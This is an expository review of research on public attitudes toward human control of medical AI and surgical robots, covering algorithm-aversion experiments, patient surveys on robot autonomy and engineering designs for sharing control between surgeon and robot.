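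Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the result but not necessarily more control. If people wanted control in order to correct the model's mistakes, they should value a large adjustment more than a small one. To test this, a second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far they could adjust the model's forecasts. When people couldn't change the forecasts, 47% chose the model, compared with 71% when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with up to 5, and 68% with up to 2. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do almost nothing for a forecast that is wrong by 17.5, and people with that limit moved the forecasts by only 1.33 on average.

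The effect held up in a replication. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), with a sample of 180, 73.9% of participants chose the model when they could adjust it and 51.1% when they couldn't. That gap of 23 percentage points is about half the gap in the original laboratory study but almost identical to the one in the online study. Showing people how the model works made no significant difference (63.9% against 60.2%), although the researchers had expected it to. This is weak evidence against the idea that people reject algorithms because they can't understand them. But the task was predicting a test score, which is very different from choosing a treatment, and 180 people are too few to rule out a modest effect.

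People seem to want a say whenever they have to commit to advice they know is imperfect, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In a further experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered 2,014 people forecasts from either an algorithm or another person. Letting participants adjust the forecasts raised the share who accepted them from 21% to 41% when they came from a person, and from 46% to 69% when they came from an algorithm.

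In all these experiments, the person who wanted control was also the person who got it. Surgeons and robot operators are in the same position, and may be happier with a machine they can override. Patients under anaesthetic can't override anything, so if they want the surgeon to have control, they must be relying on the surgeon to use it for them. The forecasting experiments don't test that kind of reliance.

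### Someone to answer for the decision

A person who must answer for a decision has a reason to make it carefully, and the patient can question them if it goes wrong. A machine can't lose its licence or feel ashamed, so people may want a responsible human even if that human never changes what the machine does.

Few experiments isolate the desire to have a responsible person in charge. *Capable but Amoral* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) varied whether an expert helping with an ethical decision was a human or an AI, and whether the expert advised or decided. Participants considered the human experts more morally trustworthy but less capable than the AI. This doesn't show how much capability they would give up to have a responsible person.

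A choice experiment can measure how people weigh who is responsible for a decision against how well an AI system performs. For *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021) invited a representative sample of Danish adults, of whom 1,027 completed the survey. Respondents imagined that a hospital was using AI to diagnose them or suggest a treatment. Twelve times, they read descriptions of three systems and chose the one they preferred, or none. The systems differed in six attributes, including responsibility for the decision and performance. Respondents often had to give up one attribute to get another, whereas an ordinary survey would have let them call all six important.

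An invented example shows how choices become weights. Suppose that systems differ in only three ways: whether a doctor or the system is responsible, whether there is an explanation, and whether the system matches or outperforms a doctor. When two systems differ only in responsibility, people choose the one that leaves a doctor responsible 16 times as often as the other. When the only difference is explanation, the ratio is 4 to 1, and for performance it is 2 to 1. The usual method scores each preference by the logarithm of its ratio, which amounts to counting doublings. Responsibility scores four, explanation two and performance one. Dividing each score by the total of seven gives weights of 57%, 29% and 14%. In a real survey, several attributes change at once, and software estimates the scores that best reproduce everyone's choices.

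The table gives the real results.

| Attribute | Least preferred version | Most preferred version | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | System responsible for the decision | Physician responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| Explanation | None available | As explainable as a physician's decision | 27.3% |
| Discrimination | System not tested for bias | System tested for bias | 14.8% |
| Performance | As good as a physician | Significantly better than a physician | 6.6% |
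| Type of decision | Treatment planning | Diagnosis | 3.0% |
| Severity of disease | Less severe and very severe | Less severe only | 1.5% |

In Ploug and colleagues' average scores, making a physician responsible instead of the system adds 3.80 points, slightly more than the 3.73 added by the best explanation, testing for bias and the best performance combined. So a typical respondent would narrowly prefer a system with a responsible physician, even if it only matched a physician's performance, offered no explanation and had never been tested for bias, over one with all three advantages but no responsible physician. The weight people gave to responsibility didn't vary significantly with how much they feared AI.

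The low weight of performance depends heavily on the options, as Ploug and colleagues acknowledge. None of their systems did worse than a physician. If the invented example also included a system that did worse, and people preferred one that equals a doctor by 64 to 1, performance would gain six doublings. It would then score 7 out of 13, or 54%, and responsibility would drop to 31%, although nobody had changed their mind about responsibility. In another study that Ploug and colleagues mention, industry experts chose AI systems to support the maintenance of aeroplane turbines. Performance had a weight of 61%, but responsibility wasn't among the attributes.

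It is also unclear how respondents understood "physician responsible for decision", which could mean that the physician makes the decision, checks it, or answers for it afterwards. Only the last is accountability. The alternative, a responsible system, is hard to make sense of and may have sounded like nobody being responsible. Some respondents may just have been expressing confidence in doctors, since 89% trusted physicians "some" or "a lot". The 46.8% is good evidence that Danes want a physician involved in the decision, but much weaker evidence of why.

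Naomi Aoki (2021) tested the effect of reassurance more directly in an online experiment. According to its title in the University of Tokyo's *Faculty news*, the assurance that "humans are still in the decision loop" is important for public trust in AI. But that assurance would also be true if the human supervisor approved everything without reading it.

### When people prefer the machine

Not all studies find that people are averse to algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation: People prefer algorithmic to human judgment* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) points out that people already rely on algorithms to find routes, partners and financial advice. In Dietvorst and colleagues' own experiment with 2,014 people, the algorithm was more popular than the human forecaster whether or not participants could adjust the forecasts, although both were described as equally inaccurate.

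Whether people prefer a human or a machine may depend largely on which human the machine is compared with. Bigman and Gray used a doctor, whereas Dietvorst used an earlier participant with no expertise, and it is easy to see why people would prefer a statistical model to that. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites work in which the descriptions of the human and the algorithm changed how competent each seemed, which could help explain why some studies find aversion to algorithms and others find appreciation. In *Human Trust in AI*, Irlenbusch (2026) reviews economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and also finds that the evidence challenges simple accounts of algorithm aversion.

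Evidence that a machine performs better can overturn a preference for a human, even in Jason's case. When Bigman and Gray gave HealthComp and Dr Jones the same 75% success rate, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it, and the other 28% preferred a doctor who failed five times as often. But the higher rate helped only when people compared the two directly. In another version, participants read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, and then each rated either the computer or the doctor. A 95% success rate made no significant difference to how acceptable they found the decision. A hospital that publishes a robot's good results may therefore persuade fewer people than it expects, unless it shows the surgeons' results beside them.

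The uniqueness experiments led to a dispute about the same issue. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) explained that people resist medical AI when all else is equal, but that this resistance is one of several considerations. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) welcomed the clarification, but complained that because the point had been played down, others had cited such research as if a machine's accuracy could never make up for people's dislike of it. In Friis and Riley's survey, support for automation rose sharply once the AI was better and cheaper, which suggests that accuracy often can make up for that dislike.

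Experience with an algorithm can make people more or less willing to rely on it. Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment had 818 participants and two rounds. Of those who could adjust the model in the first round, 30% then chose to use it with no adjustments, compared with 12% of those who had been made to use it unaltered. Having had control made people more willing to give it up, although the second group made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so may have overrated their ability. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) reports that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms human judgement. A robot that works well most of the time but fails visibly could therefore lose people's trust faster than an equally fallible surgeon.

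### From trust to safety

If people trust a supervised machine more, that may be some evidence that supervision makes it safer. Most people have had a colleague catch one of their mistakes, so their trust in a second person checking the work might reflect real experience.

People's preference for a human in these experiments can't be evidence that human control is safer, because the most relevant experiments held safety equal by design. Bigman and Gray told both groups that the operation ended the same way, and people still preferred the doctor. Ploug and colleagues described performance separately from responsibility, and respondents favoured a responsible physician even when the systems performed equally well. The preference may still be reasonable, since people can care about who decides for reasons other than safety.

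In the first round of Dietvorst and colleagues' third experiment, people who could adjust a model's forecasts as much as they liked were more satisfied than people who had to use them unaltered, but their forecasts were significantly less accurate. People who could adjust the forecasts by no more than 10 percentiles were just as satisfied as those with no limit. In the second round, participants chose their own method. The average error was 18.2 percentiles for the model alone, 17.9 with limited adjustment, 20.3 with unlimited adjustment and 24.5 for people who ignored the model, though some of these differences may reflect who chose each method.

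The same research suggests another way supervision could help. In the first two experiments, people who could adjust the model made better forecasts than people who couldn't, because many of those without control rejected the model and did worse on their own. Likewise, if a robot is safer than unaided surgery but patients refuse it without a surgeon in charge, the surgeon's presence could prevent injuries just by getting patients to accept the robot. But this works only if the robot is safer, because a reassuring supervisor would also persuade people to accept a dangerous one.

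Human supervision could be more useful in surgery than in forecasting, because a surgeon may have information that the robot lacks. Participants in the forecasting study had the same nine facts about each student as the model did, so they had little basis for correcting it. Dietvorst and colleagues note that large adjustments can improve a forecast when the person has important information that isn't available to the algorithm. A surgeon who sees bleeding that the robot can't detect has such information, but one who has only the robot's images is closer to the forecasters' position.

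## What patients and the public accept in surgery

The more a surgical robot does by itself, the less willing people are to have it in their own operation, and most want a surgeon there whatever the robot does. The numbers behind these findings are not very reliable, partly because many respondents misunderstand what surgical robots do now.

### What people think robotic surgery is

Al Dihan, Alghamdi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge, Attitude, Awareness, and Future Expectations of Robotic Surgery in Patients*, surveyed 304 patients and relatives waiting for appointments at a Riyadh hospital's surgical clinics. About 71% had never heard of robotic surgery. When asked how it works, 34.5% said the surgeon controls the robotic arms, which is true of most surgical robots on the market. Almost as many (33.6%) thought the robot operates while a trained surgeon stands by, and 9.2% thought the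 surgeon isn't in the operating theatre at all.

Al Dihan and colleagues report that 56.9% of respondents had a mistaken idea of the robot's autonomy. This includes the 14.1% who thought that the robot follows the surgeon's every command, which is a reasonable description of teleoperation. Without them, 43% believed that the robot operates by itself. Chan, Kwan and Shelat (2022) surveyed 472 patients and relatives at a clinic in Singapore for *Awareness, perception, knowledge, and attitude toward robotic surgery*. According to Al Dihan and colleagues, about 44% of those surveyed made the same mistake.

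Other surveys have found less confusion. *From expectations to experiences* (Jauniaux, Anand and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 studies with 4,033 participants. In the studies that reported on this belief, 10% to 30% of people thought the robot was completely autonomous. *Public Perception of Robot-Assisted Spine Surgery* (Fumagalli, Moniakis and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 109 visitors to an open day at a Swiss neurology and neurosurgery centre. About 80% believed that the robot couldn't make its own decisions, and 84% believed that it couldn't operate without a surgeon in the room. But these visitors had chosen to attend, and nearly a quarter worked in health care.

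This confusion affects every later answer about robotic surgery. Suppose everyone would accept a robot under the surgeon's control and nobody would accept one that operates alone. If 43% of people wrongly think that today's robots operate alone, a survey about "robotic surgery" will find 57% in favour and 43% against, even though everyone agrees on which kind of robot is acceptable. Explaining that surgeons control today's robots would then raise support to 100% without changing anyone's opinion on that question.

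In Riyadh, 21% of respondents would prefer robotic surgery, 36% wouldn't and 43% weren't sure. Half feared that a malfunction would cause internal damage, which could happen with any kind of robot. *The general public's perception of robotic surgery* (McDonnell, Devine and Kavanagh, 2024), a review of 35 studies, likewise found that people know little about how much autonomy the robot has, see robotic surgery as risky and are reluctant to undergo it. The studies were too different to pool, so nobody knows how much of the reluctance comes from misunderstanding the robot's autonomy.

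### When the surgeon controls the robot

People seem fairly willing, though not eager, to have an operation when they know a surgeon will be using the robot. Szabó, Őrsi and Csukonyi (2024), in *Robots for surgeons?*, asked 197 people online whether they would take part in an operation in which a doctor used a surgical robot. The average answer was 4.79 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint. Those who worked or studied in health care were not significantly more willing than the rest. Men were more willing than women. Among people outside health care, men averaged 5.29 and women 4.30.

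Szabó and colleagues also measured how willingness to have robotic surgery correlated with various beliefs (on a scale from −1 to 1). The strongest correlation was with the belief that the robot is reliable (0.78). Willingness was lower among people who expected the robot to make mistakes (−0.60) and higher among those who thought the surgeon competent to use it (0.53). These correlations can't show which beliefs matter to a decision, because someone who likes robots will tend both to call them reliable and to agree to robotic surgery. In addition, three quarters of the sample were between 18 and 31, an age at which few people need surgery.

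*Robotic surgery* (Brar, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a British survey in which 216 people said how they would feel if the surgeon controlling the robot were somewhere else.

| Where the surgeon is | Comfortable | Not comfortable | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not in the same room | 42.5% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| Not in the same hospital | 24.1% | 50.9% | 25.0% |
| Not in the same country | 18.4% | 62.7% | 18.9% |

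Autonomy can't explain the fall in comfort, because the robot does no more by itself when the surgeon is in another country than when the surgeon is in the next room. Respondents worried about lost internet connections and about surgeons being unable to intervene from a distance. These worries are sensible, because a surgeon in the room can turn to conventional surgery if the robot fails, while a surgeon abroad depends on whoever is at the bedside.

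Yet 63% of the same people approved of British surgeons using robots to operate on patients in developing countries. They may have assumed that those patients would otherwise get no surgery. They may also have been less cautious about other people's operations than about their own, as Longoni's participants were about medical AI. Brar and colleagues recruited respondents through their own social media accounts in 2021, and 63% of the respondents were under 25 and 36% belonged to the medical profession, so the percentages are weak evidence of opinion in Britain as a whole. The finding that comfort fell with distance is more reliable, because the same people answered all three questions.

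### From guidance to full autonomy

In *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, Shen, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared attitudes to three degrees of robot autonomy. They surveyed 1,221 American adults through Mechanical Turk in October 2020. Each participant read three definitions. A robotic surgical extender moves only when the surgeon controls it. A semiautonomous robot also uses information about the patient to guide the surgeon, but takes no action without the surgeon's input. An autonomous robot operates by itself, without direct interaction with the surgeon.

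Participants were significantly more positive about the extender and the semiautonomous robot than about the autonomous one. People with more education and people in better health were more favourable to autonomous surgery than others, but no more favourable to the other two kinds. Age, gender and previous surgery made no significant difference.

The word "semiautonomous" is misleading here because this robot, as Shen and colleagues define it, never acts independently. It belongs at about level 1 on the scale of surgical autonomy, while the autonomous robot is near the top. The survey didn't cover supervised autonomy, which is between the two. The results show that people prefer an operation performed by a surgeon over one performed by a robot without a surgeon, but they don't show how people feel about a robot that operates under supervision.

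To explain these attitudes, Shen and colleagues used a technology acceptance model, which treats willingness to accept a technology as the result of beliefs about it. They considered five beliefs and asked two or three questions about each, with answers from 1 to 7. Because a belief can't be observed directly, they treated it as a latent variable, meaning something they could infer only from the answers. A structural equation model then estimated how closely the answers reflected each belief and how strongly each belief predicted a person's overall attitude. Their result amounts to this equation:

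attitude = 0.71 × time risk + 0.61 × personal risk + 0.53 × reliability − 0.33 × usefulness − 0.01 × social risk + whatever the model leaves out

Higher scores mean a more favourable opinion, so a high score for personal risk means the person thinks the robot is safe. The units are standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread. If someone rates the robot's safety one standard deviation above average, and their other beliefs are average, the model predicts an attitude 0.61 standard deviations above average. The model accounts for 62% of the variation in attitudes.

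The table also includes Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer different questions about the same belief. Shen and colleagues consider values above 0.7 high and values below 0.5 low.

| Belief | What it covers | Weight in the model | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time risk | Lost time and inconvenience | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Personal risk | Physical safety | 0.61 | 0.22 |
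| Reliability | Whether the robot keeps working properly over time | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Perceived usefulness | Whether the robot improves care | −0.33 (not significant) | 0.59 |
| Social risk | Disapproval from friends and family | −0.01 (not significant) | 0.02 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that safety, reliability and efficiency drive attitudes. Their model supports this only weakly, although the conclusion is plausible and agrees with the correlations that Szabó and colleagues found. People should answer two questions about safety similarly, but an alpha of 0.22 means that they mostly didn't. The estimate of how much safety matters can't be much more reliable than that measure of safety. The model also can't show that social disapproval is unimportant, because the questions about it barely measured anything. The abstract adds to the uncertainty by listing time risk among the factors with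 no significant effect, although it has the largest weight in the results.

The model also cannot show whether people worry about different things as the robot does more. Shen and colleagues report a single set of weights for all three technologies, so the results would look the same even if safety mattered twice as much for an autonomous robot as for an extender. They do report alpha separately for each technology. For usefulness, it was 0.81 for extenders, 0.46 for semiautonomous robots and 0.26 for autonomous ones. Participants seem to have had a consistent opinion about the usefulness of the familiar sort of robot, but not of one they had never come across.

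Participants earned 25 cents for completing the survey, which gave them a reason to hurry. Shen and colleagues excluded anyone who failed the attention checks, such as an instruction to select the number 3, but people can pass these without thinking much about surgery. Three quarters of the participants had a college degree. Since more educated people were more favourable to autonomous surgery, the survey probably overstates public acceptance of it.

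### Robots that operate alone

The best national figure on autonomous surgery comes from a better sample but is nearly four years old. In December 2022 the Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 American adults from a randomly recruited panel, with a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. It found that 40% would want AI-driven robots used in their own surgery and 59% wouldn't (Tyson, Pasquini and colleagues, 2023, *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI*). Men (47%) were more likely than women (33%) to want this, and people with postgraduate degrees (49%) were more likely than those with a high school education or less (31%). Age made little difference.

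Tyson and colleagues describe these robots as machines in development that could complete operations fully independently of human surgeons. They add that researchers were testing the robots on parts of complex operations and expected them to make surgery more precise and consistent. The 40% figure therefore reflects opinions of a promising machine that might need no surgeon, and doesn't measure how many people would accept the same machine with a surgeon in charge.

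Many respondents may not have been thinking of an autonomous robot. Although autonomous surgical robots were still in development, 59% of respondents had heard at least a little about them, more than had heard of any of the survey's three other medical uses of AI, including mental health chatbots, which anyone could already use. Some people had probably heard of ordinary surgical robots and thought they were autonomous. Half of those who had heard of the robots would want one for their own surgery, compared with 24% of those who hadn't. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from confusing the two kinds of robot.

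Many more people (65%) would want AI in their own skin cancer screening, where software scans images of the skin and flags areas for testing, than would want a surgical robot. But only 31% would want AI to help decide how much pain medication they get after surgery, although this is also advice, and 20% would want a mental health chatbot. The surgical robot did not come last, so the answers do not depend only on whether AI advises or acts, or on the surgeon's loss of control. Expected benefits fit the answers better, at least where Tyson and colleagues asked about them. While 55% thought AI would make skin cancer diagnoses more accurate, only 26% thought it would improve the treatment of pain.

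In *Surveying public attitudes towards the use of surgery robots in Europe*, Jain and Fosch-Villaronga (2022) analysed answers from 750 Europeans they recruited through Prolific, another paid-survey site. After reading about autonomous surgical robots, 63% said they were comfortable with them as an alternative to traditional surgery. This is much higher than the American figure, but it includes 196 people who were only "slightly" comfortable. Without them, the European figure is 37%, which is much closer.

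The question also combined two arrangements, one with the surgeon completely uninvolved and one with the surgeon supervising. Some people may have been comfortable only because they imagined a supervisor. When Jain and Fosch-Villaronga asked about medical supervision separately, 88% wanted some. They present this as a rise in comfort of about 25 percentage points, but a person can prefer a supervised robot to an unsupervised one and still be uncomfortable with both. The answers strongly suggest that people want supervision, but they are a poor measure of how much it reassures them.

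Sixty-seven percent of these respondents also wanted doctors and hospitals to remain liable for harm, as they are now, even when the robot is autonomous. So they seem to want the supervisor to be accountable for the operation as well as watch it. Just over half of the sample were aged 16 to 25, which Jain and Fosch-Villaronga think may have made the results more favourable. The American survey found no age difference, which suggests that the sample's youth matters less than one would expect. A bigger problem may be that people of any age who take paid online surveys are unusually comfortable with technology.

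### What patients want from a supervised robot

*Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* (Wu, Varnado and colleagues, 2026) is about supervised autonomy, which surveys tend to skip. Between April and July 2025, researchers interviewed 50 patients who had had surgery at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, 23 of whom had undergone robot-assisted surgery. The interviews typically lasted 45 to 60 minutes. In this study, "semi-autonomous" means that the robot can carry out some actions without the surgeon's control, which the semiautonomous robot in Shen and colleagues' survey can't do. Wu and colleagues cite that survey in support of their findings, although its respondents were judging a different kind of robot.

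Of the patients, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. The share was lower when the interviewer specified what the robot would control, at 43% for the instruments (46% in the paper's abstract) and 14% for decisions that could leave the patient disabled. Patients also distinguished between operations. One woman was happy for a robot to help remove an appendix but not to do a triple heart bypass by itself.

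Wu and colleagues asked separately how much control the surgeon and the robot should have, and counted any answer above "equal control" as "high". Nearly everyone wanted the surgeon to have high control over every part of the operation, yet 38% wanted the robot to have high control over the instruments. Some patients must have given more than half of the control to each. They may have answered carelessly, or they may have wanted the robot to move the instruments while the surgeon kept the power to overrule it, which they could not express on a scale from "no control" to "total control".

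Every participant expected the surgeon to be physically present throughout, even if the robot did the work. They wanted someone who could adapt when the operation changed, oversee decisions and step in. One woman said she would ride in a self-driving car but didn't want a fully autonomous robot operating on her under anaesthesia. She would accept a semi-autonomous one if a human made the final decision. Her distinction makes sense, since a passenger can at least see what the car is doing.

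Participants also saw that a surgeon's presence might not be enough. Some worried that a fault would happen too fast for the surgeon to correct. Others feared that surgeons who relied on robots would lose their skills and be unable to finish an operation if the robot failed. Wu and colleagues think this fear is justified, citing evidence that doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies became worse at finding growths without it. These patients wanted a supervisor who could take over.

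Not every patient thought the surgeon was safer. One man, who had been fifth or sixth on his surgeon's list that day, liked the idea of a robot that wouldn't get tired. Patients also named greater precision and faster recovery as advantages. However, research staff had started each interview by presenting several benefits of semi-autonomous surgery, including some that patients later named. The 56% who were willing had therefore just heard a case for the robot, and the study had no comparison group that hadn't heard it.

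### What patients want to know before they consent

The interviewers also read from a list of 18 topics and asked which ones patients would need to know about to make an informed decision. The table gives 12 of them.

| Topic | Patients who wanted to know |
|---|---|
| How the surgical team will use the robot | 98% |
| The risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The team's experience with robot-assisted surgery | 86% |
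| Evidence that semi-autonomous robots work | 78% |
| Whether the patient's data will help to train the robot | 76% |
| How much autonomy the robot will have | 74% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a robot failure | 74% |
| Alternatives to using the robot | 74% |
| How many times the robot has performed the operation | 70% |
| The limits of what the robot can do | 60% |
| How many cases a team needs to become competent | 56% |
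| Payments from the surgeon or hospital to the robot's maker | 22% |

The high percentages aren't surprising, since patients give up nothing by asking for more information in an interview. The ranking is more informative because it shows that patients cared most about who would do what. Some compared the robot to a trainee, whose part in an operation they would also expect the surgeon to disclose. A consent form that only mentions "robotic assistance" would leave out who does what, and might even mislead patients, given how many people misunderstand robotic surgery.

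Many more patients wanted to know about the team's experience than about how many cases a team needs to become competent. But a patient who hears that the surgeon has used the robot 20 times can't tell whether that is enough without also knowing how many cases are needed.

In their own words, patients also asked about the robot's failure and complication rates, its testing and maintenance, how long it had been in use and what would happen if it broke down. They didn't want to be among the first people it operated on, so surgeons who are open about a robot being new may have trouble finding its first patient.

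### From a survey answer to a real choice

None of these surveys followed people to see what they chose when they needed an operation. Stated preferences are an unreliable guide to such choices because they change easily. After Brar and colleagues gave respondents a short passage about robotic surgery, their comfort rose significantly, although the median stayed at 7 out of 10. At the Swiss open day, the share of visitors who found the robot's presence reassuring rose from 61% to 82% after they watched it work on a model of a patient. The share who would prefer a hospital with such a robot rose from 51% to 65%. Company representatives were there to answer questions. Visitors gave their second answers on the same day, so the effect might not last.

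Jauniaux and colleagues describe larger shifts in acceptance. In one small study, 75% of people who saw an information video would choose robotic surgery, compared with 31% of those who had traditional counselling. In another, words such as "innovative" and "state of the art" made people more likely to choose the robot regardless of the clinical evidence. A video can give people a good reason to change their minds by correcting a mistaken belief about who controls the robot, but these words can't. A rise in acceptance therefore doesn't show that people understand the operation better.

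Enthusiasm for robots can also distract people from the surgeon's experience. *Patient Perceptions of Robotic-Assisted Hip and Knee Arthroplasty*, a 2026 survey of Irish outpatients, cites an American study in which nearly half of respondents preferred a surgeon who did few operations but used a robot to one who did many without a robot. This is surprising, because the public also says it wants an expert human in charge. The respondents seem to have taken the robot as a sign of quality, much as people did in Riyadh, where 62% thought that hospitals with surgical robots were better, although only 21% would prefer robotic surgery for themselves.

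Unlike someone filling in a questionnaire, a patient with a real diagnosis has usually met the surgeon, who recommends one approach and can explain why. Jauniaux and colleagues report that in several studies people either had no preference or mainly followed the surgeon's recommendation, and Wu and colleagues' participants said that trust in their surgeon would be critical to their decision. Surveys that leave the surgeon out may therefore underestimate how many patients would agree to a robot. Satisfaction after robotic surgery was between 85% and 98% in the studies that Jauniaux and colleagues reviewed, but those figures can't show how many patients would agree to a robot because they exclude people who refused one.

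The wish for a surgeon in the room may be more stable, since it appears in the British, European and American answers. But respondents didn't have to choose between a surgeon at the bedside and a shorter wait, a better result or an operation closer to home. One Vanderbilt patient, who had travelled four hours for her surgery, saw the appeal of a robot that would let a small local hospital offer the same operation.

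## How surgeon and robot share control of an operation

The patients at Vanderbilt expected a surgeon to step in if a robot went wrong. Whether a surgeon can step in depends on how the robot's design divides control. Most surgical robots follow one of four designs. In teleoperation, the surgeon makes every movement and the robot copies it. With some bone-cutting robots, the surgeon holds the tool and the robot resists if the tool reaches a boundary. Others cut by themselves, following a plan that the surgeon has approved. Experimental robots work out their own movements on soft tissue while a person supervises.

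### Teleoperation and delay

With the da Vinci robot, the surgeon sits at a console, moves the hand controls and watches the instruments through a camera. The computer applies motion scaling and tremor filtering to each hand movement before reproducing it with the instruments. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) lists both among the robot's features. Motion scaling shrinks the movement, so at a scale of 3 to 1, a hand that travels 15 mm moves the instrument 5 mm. Tremor filtering removes small, fast oscillations and keeps slower movements, which are more likely to be deliberate.

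Neither change involves any judgement about the operation. If the surgeon moves towards the wrong structure, the instrument follows, only more smoothly. The surgeon has to stop it, so safety depends on what the surgeon can see and feel. Da Vinci began transmitting a sense of force only recently.

Delay weakens this safeguard. Suppose signals take 0.3 seconds to travel from a distant surgeon to the robot and back, and the instrument is moving at 5 mm per second. A surgeon who stops the moment the instrument appears to reach its target will overshoot by 1.5 mm, because both the picture and the command to stop arrive late. Stronger scaling reduces the overshoot, since the same hand speed moves the instrument more slowly. Moving in short steps and waiting for the picture to update after each one also helps, but it makes the operation longer.

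Distance alone adds little delay. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, so a signal could go from New York to Strasbourg and back, the route of the 2001 gallbladder operation, in about 0.06 seconds. Video processing and busy networks add more delay and make it vary, which is harder to get used to than a constant lag. With force feedback, a push that reaches the surgeon's hand late can also set off an oscillation between hand and instrument.

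If the connection fails completely, the robot has to hold still on its own and someone at the bedside has to take over. *Evolving surgical teams* credits advances in networking and shared autonomy with making remote surgery more feasible. Shared autonomy helps because the robot, like a Mars rover, doesn't have to wait for a delayed signal before every movement, but a distant surgeon still sees any mistake late.

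### Boundaries and blended commands

Robots such as Mako, for knee and hip replacement, guide a surgeon who is holding the tool. The surgeon supplies the movement, and the computer tracks where the tool is relative to the planned cut. A simple way to program a boundary is to treat it as a spring:

F = k · d

Here d is how far the tool has gone past the boundary, k is the stiffness of the spring, and F is the force that pushes the tool back. Inside the permitted region the force is zero, so the surgeon can move the tool freely. If k is 10 newtons per millimetre, a tool that is 1 mm past the boundary meets a force of 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water.

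A boundary of this kind slows the surgeon but can be crossed. A surgeon who pushes with 20 newtons will stop 2 mm past the line, where the spring pushes back equally hard. Designers can allow for this by drawing the boundary 2 mm short of whatever it protects. They can also make the spring stiffer, but only up to a point. The computer corrects the force at intervals, and with a very stiff spring each correction can be too large, which makes the tool vibrate.

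The boundary is also only as accurate as the registration that matches the plan to the patient's bone. If the registration is wrong by 2 mm, the surgeon will feel firm resistance in the wrong place and none where it is needed. If the surgeon has come to rely on the resistance, this may be worse than having no boundary.

The Steady Hand robot, which Johns Hopkins University developed for work as fine as retinal surgery, uses touch instead of a map. According to *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (2017), the surgeon controls all of its movements, while the robot applies a counteracting force proportional to the force at the tool's tip. This also reduces the surgeon's tremor. Because it relies on touch, the robot doesn't need location data, but it also can't resist a movement until the tool touches something.

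A boundary acts only when the tool reaches it. Another kind of shared control mixes the surgeon's command with the robot's all the time:

u = αu_surgeon + (1 − α)u_robot

Each u is a command, such as a speed in a certain direction, and α is the surgeon's share of control, from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the surgeon has full control (pure teleoperation), and at α = 0 the robot moves by itself. In one study that Colan and colleagues reviewed, a surgeon and a robot used weights like these to share the handling of tissue. They performed better than with teleoperation alone, and most of the cuts stayed within 5 mm of the intended path, although the tissue was artificial.

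The surgeon's share of control, α, can change during the operation. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a 2026 review, describes systems that give the robot more control when it is more certain. This is dangerous if the robot is certain and wrong. Suppose α has fallen to 0.1 and the robot commands 5 mm per second towards an artery, while the surgeon commands 5 mm per second in the opposite direction. The result is 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 5, so the instrument keeps moving towards the artery at 4 mm per second. To hold it still, the surgeon would have to command 45 mm per second away from the artery. A blended system therefore needs an override that gives the surgeon full control as soon as the two commands clearly conflict.

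Combining the surgeon's and robot's steering commands can also produce an unintended movement. If the surgeon steers to the left of a blood vessel and the robot steers equally far to the right, giving both commands equal weight will send the instrument straight into the vessel.

### Plans that the robot carries out

A bone-milling robot such as TSolution One uses the registration to turn each point of the approved plan into a position in the room, then moves the cutter there. The surgeon can interrupt the robot and can easily see if the cutter is heading for the wrong side of the knee, but a cut that is 2 mm too deep is very hard to see. For errors of that size, checking the registration before milling starts matters more than watching the cutter.

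This design suits tissue that keeps its shape and position. Gumbs and colleagues describe the same arrangement in laser eye surgery, where the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, which then follows a program to reshape the cornea. They also include radiosurgery, in which a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target inside the skull. In all three procedures, the target is either held still or easy to track. The design fails when the bone shifts after registration or the surgeon finds something the scans didn't show.

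Lu and colleagues built ArthroCut, an experimental system, to address this problem by combining the scans with live video and tracking. They trained it on records of 21 knee replacements, and it chooses each movement as it goes. A filter immediately blocks commands that are out of order, such as a cut before the saw is properly aligned, without depending on anyone's attention. In seven bench trials on an artificial knee, ArthroCut had an average success rate of 86%. A failure rate of about one in seven would be unacceptable in patients, and the bench trials involved no bleeding or ligaments that could be damaged.

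### Bowel suturing in live pigs

Soft tissue bends, slides and moves with each breath, so a plan made before the operation soon goes out of date. The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) makes its plan during the operation and checks it after every stitch. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis* (2022), Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues used STAR to join two ends of small bowel in four live pigs through keyhole incisions. Surgeons in the United States join bowels or similar tubes well over a million times a year, and a join that leaks can be very dangerous.

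STAR has one arm with a suturing tool and another with a camera, which follows fluorescent markers on the bowel. It works through a cycle:

1. The operator asks for a plan. The software waits for a pause in the animal's breathing, measures the surface of the bowel and proposes two sets of stitches, after discarding any that would make the tool collide with tissue.
2. The operator chooses between evenly spaced stitches and a version with extra stitches at the corners.
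3. The robot moves to the next position and places a stitch. A human assistant clears the loose thread, and the robot pulls it tight.
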